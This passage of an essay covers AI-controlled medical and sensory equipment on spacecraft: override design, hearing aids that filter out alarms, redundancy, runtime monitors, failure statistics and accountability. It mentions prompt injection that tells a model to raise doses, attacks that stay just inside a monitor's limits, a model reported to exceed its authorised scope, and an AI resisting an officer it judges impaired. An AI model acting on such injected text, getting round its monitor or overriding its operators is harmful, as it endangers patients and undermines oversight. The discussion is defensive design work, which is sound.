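Some overrides harm the patient because the operator takes a healthy reading as a sign that the treatment is unnecessary, when the treatment is producing that reading. Suppose a controller has gradually raised a patient's oxygen to 4.5 litres a minute, which keeps saturation at 94 percent. The medical officer sees the healthy reading and the high flow, decides that the machine is wasting scarce oxygen, and turns the flow down to two litres. If each litre is worth three percentage points, saturation falls to about 86 or 87 percent.

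When the officer turns down the oxygen flow, the controller should accept the new setting, stop adjusting the valve and freeze its running total of past errors to prevent windup. If it turned the flow back up, the officer would turn it down again, and neither could predict the other's next change. The controller should also give her a forecast, such as "At two litres, saturation will probably fall below 88 percent within five minutes." If that happens, it can sound an alarm and offer to restore the previous flow with one tap.

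After the officer refuses a proposal, the AI should repeat it only if something has changed, such as a new reading, and should state what changed. It should still be able to report that the patient is getting worse. Suppose the AI proposes the same wrong dose three times and the officer has an independent 70 percent chance of catching it each time. She has only a 34 percent chance (0.7³) of refusing all three, so the wrong dose gets through about two times in three.

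The number of steps in an override should depend on its effect on the patient. Stopping an opioid that has slowed someone's breathing should take one press of a large button, but removing the limit on the next dose should take more steps, because an accidental press could kill. For a drug that is dangerous to stop, such as one that supports blood pressure, the large button should return the pump to the last rate a person reviewed, and a separate control should stop it completely.

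The hardest case is an officer whose judgement has failed, perhaps because the cabin air is bad. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a study of automated driving, proposes that a system should give up control when it judges itself less reliable than the human. Letting a system resist a person it considers less reliable than itself is much riskier, because it can misjudge the person. The study notes that drivers have fooled attention monitors by placing objects on the steering wheel, and a medical AI could mistake a busy officer's slow answer for confusion. The AI should obey the officer, keep measuring and wake someone else, unless it is preventing an immediate catastrophe within limits the crew agreed to beforehand.

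## Whether wearers can tell that their sensory equipment has changed

A medical officer who doubts an oximeter can look at the colour of the patient's lips. But if an onboard AI changes what she sees or hears, she has to judge the change with the same sense it has altered. A hearing device's noise filter may also remove an alarm, and she can't notice a sound that never reaches her. Automation bias leads people to check too little, but even a careful wearer may have no other evidence to check.

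A wearer knows at once if her helmet display goes dark, but she may not notice if it stops showing one kind of warning, because it looks the same as when there is nothing to warn about. She may also mistake a change in the equipment for a change in the world, since a dimmed display can look like dusk and a weakened hearing aid can make a crewmate seem to mumble.

Balance is especially hard to judge in weightlessness. On Earth, the gravity sensors in the inner ear can help a wearer notice that a device is giving a false sense of tilt. In orbit, these sensors have no steady pull to measure, so the wearer would have to rely on sight, perhaps by checking which way up the wall labels are.

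### Displays, suit audio, balance aids and hearing devices

Augmented-reality displays add text and images to what the wearer sees. UC Davis HRVIP Lab's *Testing in Neutral Buoyancy Laboratory* describes helmet displays that the university's engineers developed with NASA and tested between 2020 and 2022 in the pool where astronauts rehearse spacewalks. The displays would show the wearer's physiological readings, the suit's status, the steps of a task and the way back. The astronaut Kate Rubins wore another NASA prototype, Joint AR, during an exercise in an Arizona volcanic field in May 2024.

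Two experiments tested how people work with augmented reality displays for spacewalks. In *Human Systems Integration of an Extravehicular Activity Space Suit Augmented Reality Display* (Mitra, 2018), 21 military pilots and other personnel used a prototype on NASA's Mark III suit to find information and follow instructions for tasks requiring dexterity, in bright light and against a cluttered background. In *Augmented Reality in Extra-Vehicular Activities* (Manansala, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), 58 undergraduates did simulated spacewalk tasks in normal light, darkness and glare, and the researchers measured how well they detected alerts. Detecting an alert that appears is a different skill from noticing that one is missing, and to test the latter, researchers would have to remove an alert without telling the wearer.

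Spacesuits have had audio equipment for decades. Spacewalkers on the station wear a fabric cap with earphones and microphones, and they hear the suit's warning tones through the earphones. The suit also has a mechanical pressure gauge on the chest, which the wearer can read regardless of what the electronics are doing.

Balance aids have flown only as experiments. In 2004, aboard the International Space Station, the Dutch astronaut André Kuipers tried a vest that used small vibrators to indicate which way was "down". On the ground, researchers have passed weak electric currents through the skin behind the ears, either to imitate the unsteadiness astronauts feel after landing or to try to improve balance.

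Hearing devices are the most mature of these technologies on Earth. Audiologists routinely adjust hearing aids over the internet, and in 2017 the FDA approved remote programming for a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the hearing nerve electrically. The specialist talks with the wearer while making these adjustments, so the wearer can immediately say if something sounds wrong.

### A fan and an alarm at the same pitch

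Suppose a crew member wears hearing aids that the onboard AI can adjust. A cabin fan starts to whine, and she can't follow conversations. The AI proposes a filter that removes sound at the pitch of the whine, which is also the pitch of the carbon dioxide alarm. She approves it. The whine disappears and her crewmates' voices become clearer, so the change seems to have worked, even though the filter would also remove the alarm.

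Whether she can hear the alarm depends on how far it rises above the quietest sound she can detect:

*M* = *L* + *G* − *F* − *T*

Here *M* is the margin, *L* is the alarm's level at her ear, *G* is the hearing aid's amplification, *F* is the filter's reduction and *T* is the quietest level she can hear at that pitch. All are in decibels, and an increase of ten decibels sounds roughly twice as loud.

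In an illustrative case, the alarm reaches her at 65 decibels, the hearing aids add 20, and she hears nothing below 55. Before the change, the filter removes nothing, so she hears the alarm easily, with a margin of 65 + 20 − 55 = 30 decibels. After the change, the filter removes 35 decibels, so the margin falls to −5 and she can't hear the alarm. Without the hearing aids she would hear it faintly, with a margin of 10, but while she wears them the earpieces block most of the sound that might otherwise leak past. She has no reason to take them out, because they seem to be working better than before.

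The AI should have compared the filter with a list of the ship's alarms before proposing it. But the list could be incomplete, perhaps because this alarm came with a later module. After any change to the hearing aids, the ship's computer therefore plays each alarm tone and asks her to press a button when she hears it. A wristband vibrates at the start of each of ten intervals, and half of them, chosen at random, are silent in case she presses out of habit. Someone who heard nothing and guessed each time would get all ten right only about once in 1,000 tests.

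She misses every carbon dioxide tone. The computer flashes the cabin lights, and the wristband displays "CO₂ ALARM NOT HEARD". She presses a button on the hearing aid to restore the previous setting, and the test runs again. This time she hears the alarm, but the whine returns too. The crew can now repair the fan or change the alarm's pitch.

She is at risk for a few minutes if the test immediately follows the change, but could be at risk for up to 24 hours if she is tested once a day. Without tests, she might learn about the filter only when the carbon dioxide rose and a crewmate asked why she hadn't responded.

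### Announcing a fault to someone who cannot hear it

Requirement 5.2.7 in Bayt covers this kind of problem. It requires a spacecraft to detect faults that affect critical systems or crew health, and to announce them to the crew at any location. Bayt defines a fault as any undesired state of the system, not only a broken part. The filter worked as its designers intended, but its setting should count as a fault because a crew member who can't hear an alarm is in danger.

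The crew must also *receive* the announcement, wherever they are in the habitable volume, soon enough given the fault's time to effect. A loudspeaker in every module wouldn't satisfy this for someone whose hearing aids removed the tone. It is less clear how the requirement applies to an astronaut outside in a suit. "Any location" suggests it protects her, but "habitable volume" most naturally means the pressurised rooms.

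The announcement needs a separate channel because a device that has lost a sound can't reliably use sound to announce the loss. Bayt doesn't state this requirement, but it follows from the need for the crew to receive the announcement. The wristband and cabin lights work because the hearing aids don't control them.

Two channels that look separate can still fail together. Bayt describes a system with several different backups that all get their power through one conduit, so cutting it disables every backup. Similarly, if one computer produces both a helmet's warning tone and its flashing message, a single fault can remove both. Bayt also warns that identical software on several devices can fail on all of them at once, so a spare pair of hearing aids might not help either.

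The equipment that detects the fault also needs to be independent of the hearing aid, because the hearing aid's self-check would show the filter working normally. A tiny microphone in the ear canal, with its own battery and electronics, could measure the sound that comes out. During the alarm test, it would record 50 decibels instead of the expected 85.

### Comparing the safeguards

The table applies six safeguards to the hearing aids. The comparison rests on reasoning about how the equipment works, not on a trial.

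| Safeguard | How it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed feed | She can listen to amplified sound without the filter | She may not think to use it |
| Physical bypass | A switch takes the filter out even if the software has frozen | She first has to know that something is wrong |
| Independent indicator | A light or wristband announces the alarm without using sound | It may share a computer or power supply with the hearing aids |
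| Gradual change | She has time to adapt, and to object if the sound becomes unpleasant | Each step may be too small to notice |
| Test signal | It shows whether a particular alarm gets through | It can't show whether she would hear sounds that nobody tested |
| Crewmate's check | Someone with normal hearing can tell her about an alarm she missed | She may be alone, or her crewmate may have the same faulty equipment |

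Gradual change is the least reliable of these on its own. If the AI strengthened the filter by one decibel a day, each step would be about the smallest difference in loudness most people can detect, and the alarm would become inaudible after a month. Slow adjustment still makes sense for a balance aid, because a sudden change could cause nausea or a fall, but the aid would need a cap on its total change, as does a pump that raises its own rate.

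Designers can protect known alarms by sending them electronically to the earpiece after the filter. This doesn't work for sounds with no transmitter, such as a crewmate's shout or the hiss of escaping air, and noise filters are designed to remove steady sounds like that hiss. An unprocessed feed is the best protection for these sounds. The hearing aids could switch to it automatically for a few seconds every hour, even if the wearer suspects no problem.

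For a helmet display, the nearest thing to an unprocessed feed is a clear view through the visor. A display that only adds images to that view should become transparent when it loses power. One that replaced the view with camera video would leave the wearer unable to see out. An arrow on a transparent display can still point the wrong way, so the wearer might also carry a paper map or ask a crewmate to confirm the direction.

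### Equipment that cannot come off

The simplest way to check a sensory device is to remove it and compare. An astronaut outside can't do this with a helmet display, because she needs the helmet to breathe. If the display starts flashing when she is an hour's walk from the airlock, she will have to put up with it all the way back unless she can turn it off from outside the suit. She has to be able to find the switch without looking and work it in a thick pressurised glove. A balance aid with electrodes on her skin needs an outside switch for the same reason.

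A surgeon could remove an implant on Earth, but few crews could do so safely. The wearer of a cochlear implant can take off the external part, which contains the microphone and processor, but then she may hear nothing. The operation that inserts the electrodes can also destroy any natural hearing left in that ear. Switching the implant off therefore doesn't restore the hearing she had before it, and total silence would be a poor fallback.

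A better fallback would be the last program she found acceptable, stored in the part she wears. She could return to it with a physical button, without contacting the AI or anyone on Earth. If the implant failed, she would depend on text, vibration and her crewmates, so the crew should practise emergencies with her device switched off, both before and during the flight. How she consents to changes in a device she can't remove is a separate question of accountability.

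### John McFall's prosthetic leg

The best-documented example of worn personal equipment going through flight certification is the prosthesis of John McFall, a British surgeon, former Paralympic sprinter and member of ESA's astronaut reserve who lost his right leg at 19. It isn't strictly sensory hardware, because it is meant to replace movement, not to alter what he sees, hears or feels.

McFall and his prosthesis need separate approvals. SpaceDaily reported in February 2025 that ESA had announced his medical clearance for a long mission on the space station. According to *One giant leap*, in the British Medical Association's magazine *The Doctor*, a board representing all the station's international partners had to give that clearance. ESA's *Phases of Fly!* describes certifying the prosthetic hardware as a separate task. ESA's video interview *John McFall*, released in November 2025, still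 listed that certification among the next steps.

One concern is that equipment could contaminate the cabin air. McFall's socket, the part that fits over what remains of his leg, contains carbon fibre, resin and foam. The Irish Times' *Paralympian astronaut's prosthetic leg tested amid poison fears for space station* (2023) quotes him explaining that such materials give off gases, which could build up because the station constantly recycles its air. The smaller amounts of plastic in a hearing device or display would raise the same concern.

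Weightlessness can also affect how the prosthesis works. ESA's *Prostheses fit to Fly!* (2025) describes tests in May 2025 on an aircraft that flew repeated arcs, each giving 22 seconds of weightlessness. McFall squatted, walked and ran during more than 90 arcs over three flights, or roughly 34 minutes of weightlessness. For everyday walking he uses a "smart" knee whose sensors and electronics control how it moves, and some sensors rely on gravity. The team wanted to find out how the knee behaves in weightlessness and worked with its manufacturer, Ottobock, to tune it.

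Hearing devices could contain similar hidden assumptions. Sound is weaker in the thin air of a spacesuit, for example, so software that sets amplification for a normal room could make voices too quiet. The wearer's body changes too, and ESA's feasibility study considered whether changes in the volume of McFall's stump would affect the fit of his prosthetic socket. An earpiece's fit could also change in flight, letting in more or less sound even if nobody touched its settings.

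If software stiffened McFall's knee, he could watch it bend, compare it with his other leg and feel the difference at the next step. The wearer of a sensory device may have no such checks. Certification for a display or hearing device should therefore test both the device and whether the wearer notices a wrong setting. It should also cover the full range of settings that an AI may choose, because a test at one setting is weak evidence about another.

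McFall hasn't yet flown in space. In June 2026 the British government signed an agreement with Vast, an American company building a private space station. The UK government's *Astronaut with physical disability could be first to enter orbit* says he could fly to the station as early as 2027 if the partners find sponsors, and that he would study how prostheses perform in weightlessness.

### Second Sight's retinal implants

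Passing certification before launch doesn't guarantee that anyone will maintain a device years later. The American company Second Sight made the Argus II, a 60-electrode implant that let people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease of the retina, see simple black-and-white shapes such as the stripes of a crosswalk. Powell and Zhou (2026) report in *Brain-computer interface commercialization* that the company began phasing out the implant in 2019 and paused all technical support in 2020, leaving some users blind again.

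Barbara Campbell had used her visual implant for four years when it shut down in a New York subway station as she was about to go down a flight of stairs. Science Friday, quoting an investigation by IEEE Spectrum, reports that she heard several beeps and then lost the patches of light and dark the implant had given her. The implant didn't affect her hearing, so she could hear the warning and knew the device had failed, but she seems to have had almost no time to prepare.

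More than 350 people had received the implant, and Fierce Biotech's *Second Sight's bionic eyes have gone obsolete while still implanted, report finds* says upgrades and repairs were no longer available to them. An implant could keep working, but a fault that a technician would once have fixed could now end its owner's artificial sight. Sandberg, in *Your eyes will be discontinued*, compares this to "bricking", when a smart device stops working altogether because its maker no longer supports it.

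Second Sight had hoped to reach 2,000 patients within five years of approval. According to Powell and Zhou, it reached about 350 in nearly a decade and earned around $32 million, after investors and grants had provided almost $300 million. A device made only for astronauts would have far fewer customers, so a space programme would be safer with equipment that also sells widely on Earth, as hearing aids do.

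Second Sight paused support for its retinal implant less than two years after it began phasing the device out, so a manufacturer could drop a product while a crew was still on a 26-month Mars mission. The crew would need spare parts, repair tools and a copy of the software that runs without the company's servers. Someone on Earth would also need the legal right and the knowledge to fix that software.

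Powell and Zhou report that some Argus II users felt their vision kept improving after the operation. A wearer's perception can therefore change with long use even when the settings don't, so her memory of how things looked last year is a poor guide to whether someone has altered the device. She could instead repeat a short test every month, such as finding a white square on a dark screen, and compare the scores. If her score dropped suddenly, the crew would check the settings, the hardware and her eyes.

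## Whether the onboard system can be shown to be reliable

With a monthly test, a wearer can detect a change in her implant only after it has happened. Before launch, the crew needs evidence that the software making these changes will rarely issue a dangerous command, and that something will stop such a command before it harms the patient.

Jones, Stafford and colleagues, in *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy*, distinguish "trusted" from "trustworthy". A system is trusted once the person assessing it has enough confidence in it, and trustworthy if it deserves that confidence. A crew that has watched a pump run well for six months will probably trust it, but whether it is trustworthy also depends on what it would do in conditions that haven't come up yet.

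### Backups that fail together

Under requirement 5.2.2 in Bayt, a spacecraft must tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophe. Designers use a safety analysis to decide whether it should tolerate more, and whether the backup should be identical to the original system or different. The main exemptions cover structures such as pressure vessel walls. NASA's technical authorities and the director of Johnson Space Center must agree to any others.

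Designers can't count emergency equipment toward this requirement. Bayt's examples of such equipment include emergency breathing masks, so a hand-squeezed bag kept only for emergencies probably wouldn't count as a ventilator's backup, though the crew should still carry one.

Suppose a pump delivers noradrenaline, a drug that supports blood pressure, to a patient with a severe infection. A second, identical pump protects her if the first one's motor burns out, but not if the program they share fails. That program calculates how fast her pressure is falling by dividing the change by the time since the last reading. When someone corrects the ship's clock, that time comes out as zero, and both pumps stop because the program can't divide by it.

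Bayt calls this kind of fault, a software common mode failure, the "most insidious". Computers that vote on each output can outvote one broken machine, but they can't detect an error they all make. Restarting them may take too long to save the patient.

A software error shared by redundant computers can be a greater risk than their independent failures. Suppose each of three computers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a treatment, and the system works as long as two are healthy. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing two or more is about 3 × (1/1,000)², or 3 in a million. Now suppose 5 percent of each computer's failures come from a software error that stops all three. The chance of that is 0.05 × 1/1,000, or 50 in a million, and adding a fourth identical computer would not reduce it. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI for engineering and operations, reports that operating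 experience in the nuclear industry also points to software faults in every identical copy as the main concern about simultaneous failures.

The usual defence is dissimilar redundancy, a backup that works in a different way. For the noradrenaline, the backup could be an elastic reservoir that squeezes the drug through a narrow tube at a fixed rate, with no software or battery. It is less accurate than the pump and can't respond to the patient, but correcting a clock won't stop it. It also needs its own line into a vein, because a blockage in a shared line could stop both.

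Having a second team write a second program improves reliability less than one might expect. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* describes an earlier experiment in which programs written from the same specification failed together more often than chance would predict. If the specification omits clock corrections, for example, both teams may forget them. Prokop concludes that a dissimilar backup needs its own requirements and tests, and that a different programming language matters much less.

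NASA prefers a backup that fully controls the hazard. If that is impractical, Bayt allows a programme to plan to repair the software before harm occurs, or to accept the risk and document why. More backups aren't always safer, because they add mass and complexity. Bayt also says that work remains to determine whether these requirements are suitable and adequate for missions to Mars.

### Software that keeps running and gives the wrong answer

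Requirement 5.2.6 covers software that keeps running but behaves dangerously. If the behaviour of critical software could cause a catastrophe, the spacecraft must have a way to mitigate it. Bayt's reason is that it is hard to prove complex software free of hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer therefore can't satisfy the requirement with thorough testing alone. It has to assume that the pump's software will one day command a lethal rate, and show what would protect the patient.

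Prokop studied 55 software incidents between 1962 and 2023, mostly in aerospace. In 47 of them the software produced a wrong output, and in the other eight it stopped or lagged badly. Restarting would have fixed only four of the 55, including one of the wrong outputs. A watchdog timer, which restarts a computer that has stopped responding, would therefore have been little use in most of these cases.

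Three of the incidents involved medical equipment. In one, software in the Alaris infusion pump was linked to 55 injuries and one death. In another, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients lethal doses in the 1980s.

In 40 percent of the incidents, additional code could have prevented the problem. That code was often missing because nobody had foreseen the situation. In 2007, for example, the computers of F-22 fighters crashed when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line.

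These percentages have some bias because Prokop's teams collected accidents, losses and near misses, which would seldom include a computer that froze and restarted harmlessly. The true share of silent failures is therefore probably above 15 percent, and restarting probably works more than 7 percent of the time. The judgement that a restart would have helped was also subjective. The incidents still show that a pump needs protection from wrong commands that look plausible, as well as from a computer that stops responding.

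NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) recommends protections including independent monitoring, manual override and a simple backup with different requirements. It also suggests making the system less dependent on software.

### What engineers can test

Engineers can learn most about a fixed control law, such as the oxygen formula described earlier. They can read every line and prove that the flow never exceeds five litres a minute, because the last step replaces any higher number with five.

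NASA's software handbook recommends tests that cover all safety-critical code and show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If a controller raises the oxygen only when the reading is low and two sensors agree, three tests are enough: one where both conditions are true, one where only the reading is low, and one where only the sensors agree.

*Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) gives a stronger result for a fixed formula that controls insulin delivery. It proves that blood sugar stays within set bounds as long as meals and differences between patients stay within stated limits. In simulations, none of a range of virtual patients had dangerously low blood sugar. But *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) describes how people who use automated insulin systems often also give themselves doses by hand, so a proof about the automatic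 doses may not cover all the insulin they receive.

A narrow model, such as a neural network that turns six readings into an insulin dose, learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers can define a valid range for each reading and test millions of combinations, and for a small network they can sometimes prove limits on the output. But they learn almost nothing from checking that their tests run every line of code, because a network may do the same multiplications for every patient, so a single test can run every line. The network's behaviour depends on the numbers it learned, and nobody can check those by reading them.

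A general language model, like those in the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, accepts almost any text, so engineers can't list its possible inputs. A medical officer might write "she's gone a bit quiet since the last dose" instead of entering a breathing rate. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that formal proof is impractical for such models because they are so large and because correct output is hard to specify. It proposes using a language model as an assistant and having something else check its output wherever possible. Examination scores like those of NASA's assistant can show that a model often gives good advice, but not how often it would propose a lethal dose.

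### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

If engineers can't prove that a system is safe, they can test it repeatedly and count the failures. Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of failure, independently of the others. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, taking natural logarithms of both sides gives −*np* ≈ −3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If they planned to allow one failure, they would need about 47,000 trials.

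Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. If the AI issues 1,000 commands during a mission at that rate, the chance of at least one dangerous command is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would require a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000, which takes 300,000 trials to demonstrate.

The trials also have to be independent. A controller that acts once a minute makes 30,240 decisions in three weeks, but if they all concern one patient, they provide little evidence about the next. Suppose engineers collect 1,000 decisions from each of 30 patients. A common correction divides the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of decisions per patient and *r* is the correlation between outcomes in the same patient. If *r* is 0.05, the 30,000 decisions count as only about 590 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about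 1 in 200. If nothing has failed, engineers can't estimate *r* from the data and have to assume a value.

A computer could simulate 30,000 separate patients overnight, but the bound would apply only to simulated patients. If 2 percent of real treatments involve something the simulator leaves out, such as a bubble in the drip line, and the controller fails in a tenth of those, these failures alone give a rate of 1 in 500, 20 times the bound.

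Flight data can't supply the missing evidence, because fewer than 1,000 people have ever been in orbit. Even if all of them had needed the pump and it had never failed, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be above 3 in 1,000. Records of equipment faults are also hard to obtain. Jones and colleagues found barriers to collecting and sharing data on problems in space systems.

A crew member's body may also differ from those in the trials. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how such differences affect learned insulin controllers. They trained the controllers with eight methods that penalise unsafe behaviour. Each controller learned from one simulated patient, then treated others whose bodies absorbed and responded to insulin differently.

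Seven of the eight methods kept the training patients' blood sugar in the healthy range for 83 to 89 percent of the time, but managed only 74 to 78 percent for new patients. The eighth did badly with everyone. Training on a single patient made this a harsh test, and a manufacturer would use many more. But if nobody in the training data had spent six months in weightlessness, a crew member could differ from that data as much as the new patients did.

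The fair comparison for an onboard system is with the care a crew would otherwise receive, and no medical officer has treated 30,000 patients without a mistake either. It may still be reasonable to demand a stronger record from a machine, because a person can explain an unusual decision and ask for help, and two physicians don't usually make exactly the same mistakes, while every copy of a model may have the same flaw. Even so, a programme might reasonably accept a weaker bound for a treatment that nobody aboard could give safely by hand.

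### A monitor between the model and the pump

Engineers can avoid proving that a complex model is safe by placing a simpler program, called a monitor, between it and the pump. The monitor checks each command the model proposes and can replace an unsafe command with a safe one. According to *GURU*, researchers have applied this method, known as runtime assurance, to aircraft flight control and spacecraft autonomy.

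The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which has a capable but unproven controller, a monitor, and a simple, verified backup controller. Zheng and colleagues say this separates "capability" from "authority". The model can be as sophisticated as its designers like, but it controls the pump only while its commands pass the monitor's checks.

In a hypothetical case with illustrative numbers, the patient with the severe infection is receiving five micrograms of noradrenaline a minute. Her average blood pressure is 62 millimetres of mercury, and the flight surgeon wants it between 65 and 75. The surgeon has set four checks for the monitor. The third uses a simple prediction that each extra microgram a minute raises her pressure by two millimetres.

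| Check | The AI commands 8 micrograms a minute | The AI commands 50 micrograms a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than 20 | Pass | Fail |
| Change of no more than 2 in five minutes | Fail: the change is 3 | Fail: the change is 45 |
| Predicted pressure between 60 and 90 | Pass: 62 + (2 × 3) = 68 | Fail: 62 + (2 × 45) = 152 |
| Recent readings from two sensors that agree | Pass | Pass |
| Result | The monitor reduces the rate to 7 | The monitor gives control to the backup, which sets the rate to 6 |

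The command for eight is only slightly too high, so the monitor trims it to seven, which should bring her pressure to 66. The command for 50 suggests a serious fault, perhaps a misplaced decimal point. Trimming it to seven would leave a possibly faulty program in control, so the backup controller takes over. It adds one microgram a minute when her pressure is below 65 and subtracts one when it is above 75. The monitor alerts the medical officer, and the AI regains control only when the officer allows it.

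*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes the same general approach, in which a monitor predicts the system's next state and switches to a backup if the prediction is unsafe. Predictions can be wrong, so the limits need a margin. Kwon and colleagues express this mathematically for blood sugar. Suppose harm begins below 70 milligrams per decilitre and the monitor blocks any dose it predicts will take the level below 80. If the prediction has at most a 5 percent chance of being more than 10 too high, the true level after any allowed dose has at least a 95 percent chance of staying at 70 or above over the period of the prediction.

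The monitor should run on its own hardware, because otherwise one crash could stop both it and the AI. The monitor could also become a single point of failure. If it stops, the pump should continue under the backup controller or at a rate that a person has approved.

### An error that passes every check

Now suppose the noradrenaline is running at seven micrograms a minute and the patient starts to bleed internally. The AI attributes her falling pressure to the infection. Every five minutes, the bleeding lowers her pressure by two millimetres, and the AI offsets the drop by increasing the infusion rate by one microgram a minute, so her pressure stays at 66.

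Every command passes all four checks. After 65 minutes the drug rate has reached its maximum of 20, and the patient has lost a great deal of blood. She needed someone to stop the bleeding and replace the lost fluid, but the monitor checks only the drug rate, her blood pressure and the quality of the readings.

A fifth check could sound an alarm after three consecutive increases fail to raise her pressure, like the earlier alarm for an oxygen reading that doesn't rise. But each extra check makes the monitor harder to verify. Zheng and colleagues accept that some safety properties can't be monitored in operation because they depend on physical conditions that nobody is measuring. Internal bleeding may be one such condition until the medical officer examines the patient or scans her abdomen.

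Kwon and colleagues also tested their insulin controllers with a monitor that forecast each patient's blood sugar after several possible doses and steered the controller away from doses likely to cause trouble. For simulated patients with type 2 diabetes and insulin pumps, the monitor raised the time in the healthy range by about 14 percentage points with two of the methods, to 93 and 95 percent. The gains were smaller in type 1 diabetes, and two methods showed no improvement. In patients without pumps, blood sugar swung more widely with some methods.

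This monitor is not the simple, verified program that Simplex requires, because its forecasts come from another neural network. It also makes risky doses less likely but doesn't rule them out, so the guarantee above applies only to the doses it approves. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or sudden stress could make the forecasts wrong. However, a simpler monitor with fixed rules often did worse than no monitor, because it repeatedly gave too much insulin for high blood sugar and then recommended food when the level fell too low.

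Regulators are also developing ways to assess learned components. *GURU* describes aviation guidance that calls for independent verification while learned components are being developed and used, and a joint process standard that the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are working on. None of these studies put a learned controller in charge of an astronaut's treatment.

### Radiation and drifting sensors

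Radiation can change software that was correct at launch. A charged particle passing through a memory chip can flip a bit between 0 and 1. The monitor's maximum rate of 20 is 00010100 in binary. Flipping the second digit from the left turns it into 84, so the command for 50 would pass the first check. The monitor can store three copies of the limit and use the value that at least two share. This protects against radiation because a particle usually damages only one copy, but it doesn't protect against a programming error that is present in all three.

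A small program also has fewer bits for radiation to flip. A language model with 24 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 384 billion bits. If one bit in ten billion flipped each day (an illustrative rate, without error-correcting memory), the model would have about 38 flips a day, while a 10,000-bit monitor would average one every million days. Most flips in the model would probably have no noticeable effect, but one could change a recommendation without producing an error message.

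Sensors can fail gradually. If a blood-pressure sensor drifts down by half a millimetre of mercury each day, its reading will be ten millimetres too low after 20 days. A controller that keeps the reading at 70 will then be keeping the patient at 80 and giving her more of the drug than she needs. Two sensors of the same model may drift together, so their agreement would not show that either is accurate. The medical officer could check both against an arm cuff once a day. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise recommends that autonomous systems use different algorithms or types of sensor, because identical ones can share faults.

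Sudden errors need a different check. According to Prokop, spikes in a Qantas airliner's sensor data made the plane pitch down in 2008, seriously injuring 12 people. A monitor can reject a reading that changes more in one second than the body could, but this check would not catch slow drift.

Software errors can also build up over time. In 1991, a rounding error in a Patriot missile battery grew the longer the system ran, until the battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers. NASA therefore advises testing with real sensors for the expected length of the mission if possible. A programme may not be able to complete such a test before a 26-month voyage, but it could keep an identical system running on Earth, starting months before launch.

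### Changing the software in flight

A long mission will probably need software updates, if only to fix faults that appear after launch. But an update weakens the evidence from earlier tests. If engineers run 30,000 trials on one version and then retrain the model, those trials don't directly bound the new version's failure rate.

NASA's handbook calls for a safety review of every software change and strict control of which version is in use. Under Bayt's rules, a substantial change to the system requires a new human-rating certification. Zheng and colleagues suggest that engineers may not need to verify everything again if they can show that a new component provides the same guarantees to the rest of the system. This approach suits a model whose commands are limited by a monitor, because those limits stay the same when the model is updated. The update could still make the model worse at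 recognising internal bleeding, and the monitor wouldn't prevent that.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that Simplex was originally a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update them while they ran. A crew could use it to introduce a new dosing model. The new model would first calculate doses for a week without controlling the pump, while the medical officer and doctors on Earth compared its doses with the old model's. The crew would keep the old version ready and avoid switching in the middle of a treatment.

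Wrong settings can be as dangerous as faulty code. In 2015, an Airbus A400M crashed on a test flight because software parameters were missing after installation, and four people died. NASA recommends validating data before each use. For a pump, that includes the concentration of the drug. If the record gives 16 micrograms per millilitre but the syringe contains 64, a command for seven micrograms a minute delivers 28, and a monitor that uses the same record would not detect the error.

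Sending a whole new model to Mars could also take days. At an illustrative rate of two megabits a second, the 384 billion bits above would take 53 hours to send, even without interruptions. It might be better for engineers to send a small correction, or tell the crew to turn off the faulty function and use the backup.

### Security and authorised scope

An attacker who could send a false command or update might use a pump to kill a patient. The ship's computer should therefore accept only updates with a valid digital signature, a code that can be produced only with a secret key. Bayt includes NASA's Space System Protection Standard in the rules for deep-space missions, and counts ground software as critical if its behaviour could lead to a catastrophe. The software that prepares updates on Earth would probably count as critical.

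Language models also sometimes follow instructions hidden in the text they read. Someone could insert a line in a medical document telling the model to raise every dose. The monitor would reject a command for 50 micrograms whatever its cause, but an attacker who knew the limits could stay just inside them. An attacker who could change the limits would be even more dangerous. One safeguard would be a physical switch beside the pump that the medical officer would have to turn before anyone on Earth could change the limits.

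In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model that, in internal tests, did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is a good reason not to rely on a written instruction such as "never exceed 20 micrograms a minute", even with a highly capable model.

OpenAI's tests don't show that a restricted medical system would break its limits. A model that can only send a proposed rate to a separate monitor has far fewer ways to exceed its authority than one with access to many tools and networks. But the monitor offers little protection if the model can also edit the monitor's settings or reach the pump through the ship's network. The tests also don't show whether a medical model would choose the right dose within its limits, which the AI failed to do for the bleeding patient.

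## Who is accountable for a change to crew equipment

When an onboard AI chooses a wrong dose within its limits, people have to answer for the harm. Suppose an AI runs a morphine pump on the International Space Station (which has no such system), and a person approves each dose. The patient has severe pain from a kidney stone and has had five two-milligram doses in the past day. Since an update two weeks ago, the software has sometimes mistaken a day's total for a single dose, and at three in the morning it proposes ten milligrams. The crew medical officer, who has just woken up after a 16-hour workday, approves it. The patient stops breathing. Her crewmates revive her, but she has lasting memory problems.

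Six people made decisions that led to this.

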